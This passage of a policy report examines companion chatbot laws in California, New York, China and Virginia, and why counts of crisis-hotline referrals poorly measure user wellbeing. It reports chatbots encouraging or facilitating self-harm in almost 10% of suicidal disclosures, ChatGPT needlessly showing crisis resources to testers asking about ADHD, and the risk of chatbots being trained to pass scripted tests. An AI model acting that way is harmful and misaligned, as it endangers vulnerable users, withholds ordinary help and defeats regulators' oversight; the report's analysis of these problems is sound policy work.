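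The audits will reveal much more than SB 243's reports, but only the auditor will see most of it. The Attorney General receives a summary and can demand the full report only for cause, and the report then stays confidential. The public gets a high-level summary. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion chatbots* (2026) describes an earlier version of the bill that would have let researchers use anonymised audit data, but the final text doesn't include this. Auditors must describe how the operator tested its safeguards, but they don't have to find out whether the children who use the chatbot are better or worse off.

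Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue don't need audits until 2032, but they still have to carry out risk assessments and follow the rules on time limits and behaviour. The delay probably applies to the makers of most specialist companion apps. In a study that JCOTS cites, researchers posed as adolescents in crisis to 25 chatbots. Companion chatbots responded appropriately 22.2% of the time, compared with more than 80% for general-purpose chatbots.

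SB 867, on toys that contain companion chatbots, amends the 2025 law's definitions section, according to LegiScan's *CA SB867* (2026). Another bill to amend the law, SB 300, stalled in August, according to CalMatters' *SB 300* (2026).

### What a count of referrals can show

In his message vetoing AB 1064, a stricter bill, Newsom wrote that SB 243's reporting would help policymakers understand how companion chatbots might affect mental health. A count of referrals isn't well suited to that purpose. If an operator reports 9,000 referrals one year and 10,000 the next, the increase could have any of the three explanations in the table.

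| | Conversations with suicidal thoughts | Correct referrals | Needless referrals | Reported count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10,000 | 8,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Second year, if more users are in distress | 11,250 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Second year, if detection has improved | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Second year, if the system refers too readily | 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

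An increase in hotline referrals could mean that users are worse off, that the operator is doing a better job, or that more people were referred after asking about something harmless, such as a crime novel.

Comparing companies is just as difficult. Here are two hypothetical operators of the same size that issue one referral per conversation.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 20 million | 20 million |
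| Conversations with suicidal thoughts | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Correct referrals | 9,000 | 8,000 |
| Needless referrals | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Reported count | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Conversations missed | 1,000 | 32,000 |

Both companies would tell the state they made 10,000 referrals, although B left 32 times as many suicidal conversations without one. Their referral rates would also match, at one per 2,000 conversations. The useful denominator is the number of conversations in which someone expressed suicidal thoughts. An operator that misses most of these can't get that number by counting its own flags, but it can estimate it as OpenAI could for its weekly figures, by multiplying the reported count by precision (the share of referrals that were correct) and dividing by recall (the share of suicidal conversations that led to a referral). A's precision and recall are both 90%, which gives 10,000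 × 0.9 / 0.9 = 10,000. B's are 80% and 20%, which gives 10,000 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 40,000. If California collected precision and recall along with the count, it could tell the two companies apart.

A gap this wide is realistic. In the study of simulated adolescent emergencies, general-purpose chatbots gave specific referrals 73.3% of the time and companion chatbots 11.1%. If a general-purpose chatbot and a companion chatbot each had 10,000 real crisis conversations and performed as they did in the study, the general-purpose chatbot's operator would report about 7,330 referrals and the companion chatbot's operator about 1,110. A reader who took referrals as a sign of trouble would wrongly conclude that the companion chatbot was safer.

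The state would also need a common unit. Under SB 243, operators count the notifications they issued, not the people who received them. If Ruth sends fifteen messages in one night about wanting to die, a company that shows the hotline once per conversation adds one to its count, while a company that shows it after every message adds fifteen. The law also doesn't specify whether the count covers only Californians, or whether a phone number in the chatbot's own reply is a "notification". Companies could also set different thresholds for suicidal ideation, as OpenAI did in its own estimates of users and messages.

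Even a perfectly consistent count of referrals would leave out the rest of the chatbot's reply. JCOTS cites another result from Moore and colleagues' study of people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. When users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in almost 10%. A chatbot could encourage or facilitate self-harm directly under a hotline banner, and the operator would still count a referral.

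Publishing the number of crisis referrals could also change how operators make them. An operator that fears a headline about its 10,000 suicidal users could refer fewer people, while one that fears a lawsuit could show a hotline whenever a user mentions sadness, much as ChatGPT gave crisis resources to testers who asked about ADHD. Either change would make the referral system less useful, even though the reported number would still be accurate.

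### New York, China and Virginia

New York passed its AI companion law before California did, as part of its 2025 state budget. The law, which is in the state's General Business Law, applies to chatbots that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal ideation, and remind people every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from violators. New York's law therefore has a clearer enforcer than SB 243, but it doesn't require an annual report, so the public may learn little about companies that haven't been sued.

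China regulates emotional dependence more directly. Five government agencies issued the final rules on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. According to a translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), they cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. The draft, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), did not require the emotional interaction to be continuing. The final wording makes it easier to exclude services whose emotional interaction is brief, such as a shopping assistant that apologises for a late parcel.

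Operators of AI companion and emotional interaction services in China must detect emotional distress, intervene in crises and limit excessive use, according to China's state news agency, Xinhua (2026). Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) adds that they must carry out safety assessments and give extra protection to minors and elderly users.

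These duties address wellbeing more directly than a count of hotline notices does, but they are harder to carry out. A suicidal message appears in the chat, but whether use is excessive depends on what it replaces, which a usage log doesn't show. A strict limit would interrupt Ruth even if she were only finishing her grant application, and a lenient one might not help her if she had quit her choir.

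The Chinese scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the rules' criteria for identifying vulnerable people are too narrow and should take account of a person's mental state. They have a point, since a contented 70-year-old may need less protection than a 35-year-old who is becoming psychotic. But an operator would need much more sensitive information than a date of birth to identify the 35-year-old.

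One of the two bills that Virginia's legislature sent to JCOTS for study would have required operators to identify users who were becoming emotionally dependent and reduce the risks to them. The report's recommendations, published in August 2026 and not yet law, omit this duty and focus on design features that might make anyone dependent. Chatbots would give every user a break reminder every two hours and an easy way to leave. By default, they would limit flattery, avoid romantic conversation and not present themselves as human. Adults with an account could choose a more intimate version.

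The recommendations would apply to all AI chatbots, because people also use chatbots emotionally when they aren't sold for that purpose. In a British survey of people who used AI for emotional support, only 5% used a chatbot marketed for companionship. A company could get an exemption by showing that its safeguards work, or by building a chatbot that can't hold long or continuing conversations.

Lawmakers who regulate design don't have to decide which users are dependent, but they do have to know which features cause harm. JCOTS acknowledges little evidence of cause and effect across whole populations. Kirk and colleagues' cooler chatbots, for example, reduced attachment without measurably improving wellbeing. A design rule can also remove something useful. ChatGPT for Teens may have lost some of its safety checks when it stopped asking so many follow-up questions. The report proposes acting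 on the best available evidence and having the commission review the data after a year.

The proposals for Virginia would collect that data better than California's law does. Operators would report how many crisis referrals they made and under what conditions, as well as inappropriate replies to people in crisis. They would file risk assessments and an annual report on users' complaints with the state's mental health department. Local mental health agencies would also record crises linked to digital products, giving the state some information that doesn't come from the companies' own logs. Virginia would still need staff who could interpret the data, and JCOTS concedes that no state agency currently has the technical expertise.

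| Approach | Status in December 2026 | What operators must detect or change | What they must report or assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | In force, with first reports due from July 2027 | Expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Number of referrals, and protocols |
| New York's companion law | In force | Expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | No annual report |
| China's interim measures | In force since 15 July 2026 | Distress, crises and excessive use | Safety assessments |
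| Virginia's recommendations | Not law | Crises, and features that prolong or deepen use | Risks, referrals and their conditions, bad replies, complaints |

California's approach may spread further than the others within the United States. About 100 chatbot bills appeared in 34 states in 2026, and 16 had become law by the end of July. Several states, including Colorado, Oregon and Washington, based their proposals on SB 243. If each state defines a referral differently, a national operator could publish several incompatible counts of the same conversations.

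### What investigators have demanded

Investigators can demand documents that annual reports would not contain. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent orders to Alphabet, Character.AI, Meta, Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked what the companies had done to evaluate the safety of chatbots that act as companions, limit harm to children and teenagers, and tell users and parents about the risks.

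In June 2026, attorneys general from several states subpoenaed OpenAI about user safety, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). The company replied that it took their concerns seriously, would respond "constructively" and already had measures to protect people.

In October the FTC confirmed that it had also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency had asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. These documents could show who knew about particular failures, but they probably wouldn't show how common those failures are unless investigators also ask for classifier results and error rates, and comparisons between model versions.

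None of these demands appears to have led to any published wellbeing data as of December 2026. Companies' answers normally stay confidential during an investigation, and a public report can take years. For example, the FTC ordered social media and video streaming companies to hand over information in December 2020 and published its findings in September 2024. OpenAI replaced its everyday model several times in 2026, so a report that took as long would describe products that hardly anyone still used.

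Lawsuits may make companies' figures public sooner. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that the company used addictive design to hook minors. Florida sued OpenAI in June, alleging that the company promoted ChatGPT in a way that led people to believe it had clinical expertise. JCOTS notes that much of the hard data on social media came from whistleblowers, journalists and lawsuits. Litigation can reveal a company's own research, but each side chooses exhibits that help its case, so the public may see the most alarming and most reassuring charts without the study needed to interpret them.

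### Box-ticking and monitoring

Companies have mostly objected to the burden of these laws. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) called an early version of Adam's Law "an important step in the right direction" but opposed it unless legislators amended it. Industry critics also complained that the bill was too prescriptive and overlapped with SB 243, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026).

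Mandates may also encourage box-ticking. An operator can meet SB 243's main duties with a banner, a web page and a reported number. Its staff may then spend their time documenting the banner instead of finding out whether it helps anyone. The company can also cite its compliance when critics ask for better evidence.

This objection is stronger for some companies than for others. In the study of 25 chatbots, all the general-purpose ones had an explicit policy on self-harm content, but only 46.7% of the companion chatbots did, so even a crude legal minimum would have improved more than half of the companion apps. JCOTS adds that voluntary promises did little to reduce the harms of social media. OpenAI already had a crisis protocol, so SB 243 adds little in its case except the count, which makes the quality of that count more important.

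Some duties are harder than others to meet with paperwork alone. Under Adam's Law, an operator that tests its chatbot only on public benchmarks must justify running no other tests. Its auditor must describe how the safeguards were tested for effectiveness, and the lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury. A company could still choose easy tests, but it would have to describe them to someone who can compare them with other companies' tests.

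The other main argument is that these laws encourage companies to monitor their users. An operator can't refer everyone who mentions suicide unless its software checks every conversation, and China's rules also give companies a reason to look for signs of distress. Rules for minors can lead companies to collect more information about every user's age. The privacy objection to monitoring, which also arose in Allan Brooks's case, is stronger when a law requires the monitoring and users can't avoid it by choosing another product.

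The California laws limit some of this intrusion, as defenders can point out, but they don't stop a company from keeping a label such as "suicidal" on a user's account. SB 243 bars personal information from the annual report. Adam's Law lets a company avoid checking ages if it gives every user the main protections meant for children. Under the same law, if a child seems about to attempt suicide, the operator can connect her directly to a crisis line instead of alerting a parent. It shouldn't send an alert that could put her in serious danger, as one might for Amara, the fictional 14-year-old whose father is abusive.

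Better measurement wouldn't always require more monitoring. California could estimate recall without anyone reading private chats, by sending the same 500 scripted crisis conversations to every operator's chatbot. If a chatbot gave referrals in 90% of them, the margin of error would be less than three percentage points. The scripts would need to include plain statements, hints and long conversations. The state would have to keep them secret and replace them regularly, or companies would train their chatbots to pass. To estimate precision, clinicians could review a few hundred real referrals from users who had agreed to it.

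A proposed federal law, the SAFE BOTs Act, would address wellbeing more directly by ordering a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health. The study could follow the same children over time instead of counting the banners shown to users. But JCOTS reports that the bill would also block state laws on the matters it covers. If Congress passed it in 2027, the study might not finish until 2031, and in the meantime states could lose the power to require some of the data that would help them set policy.
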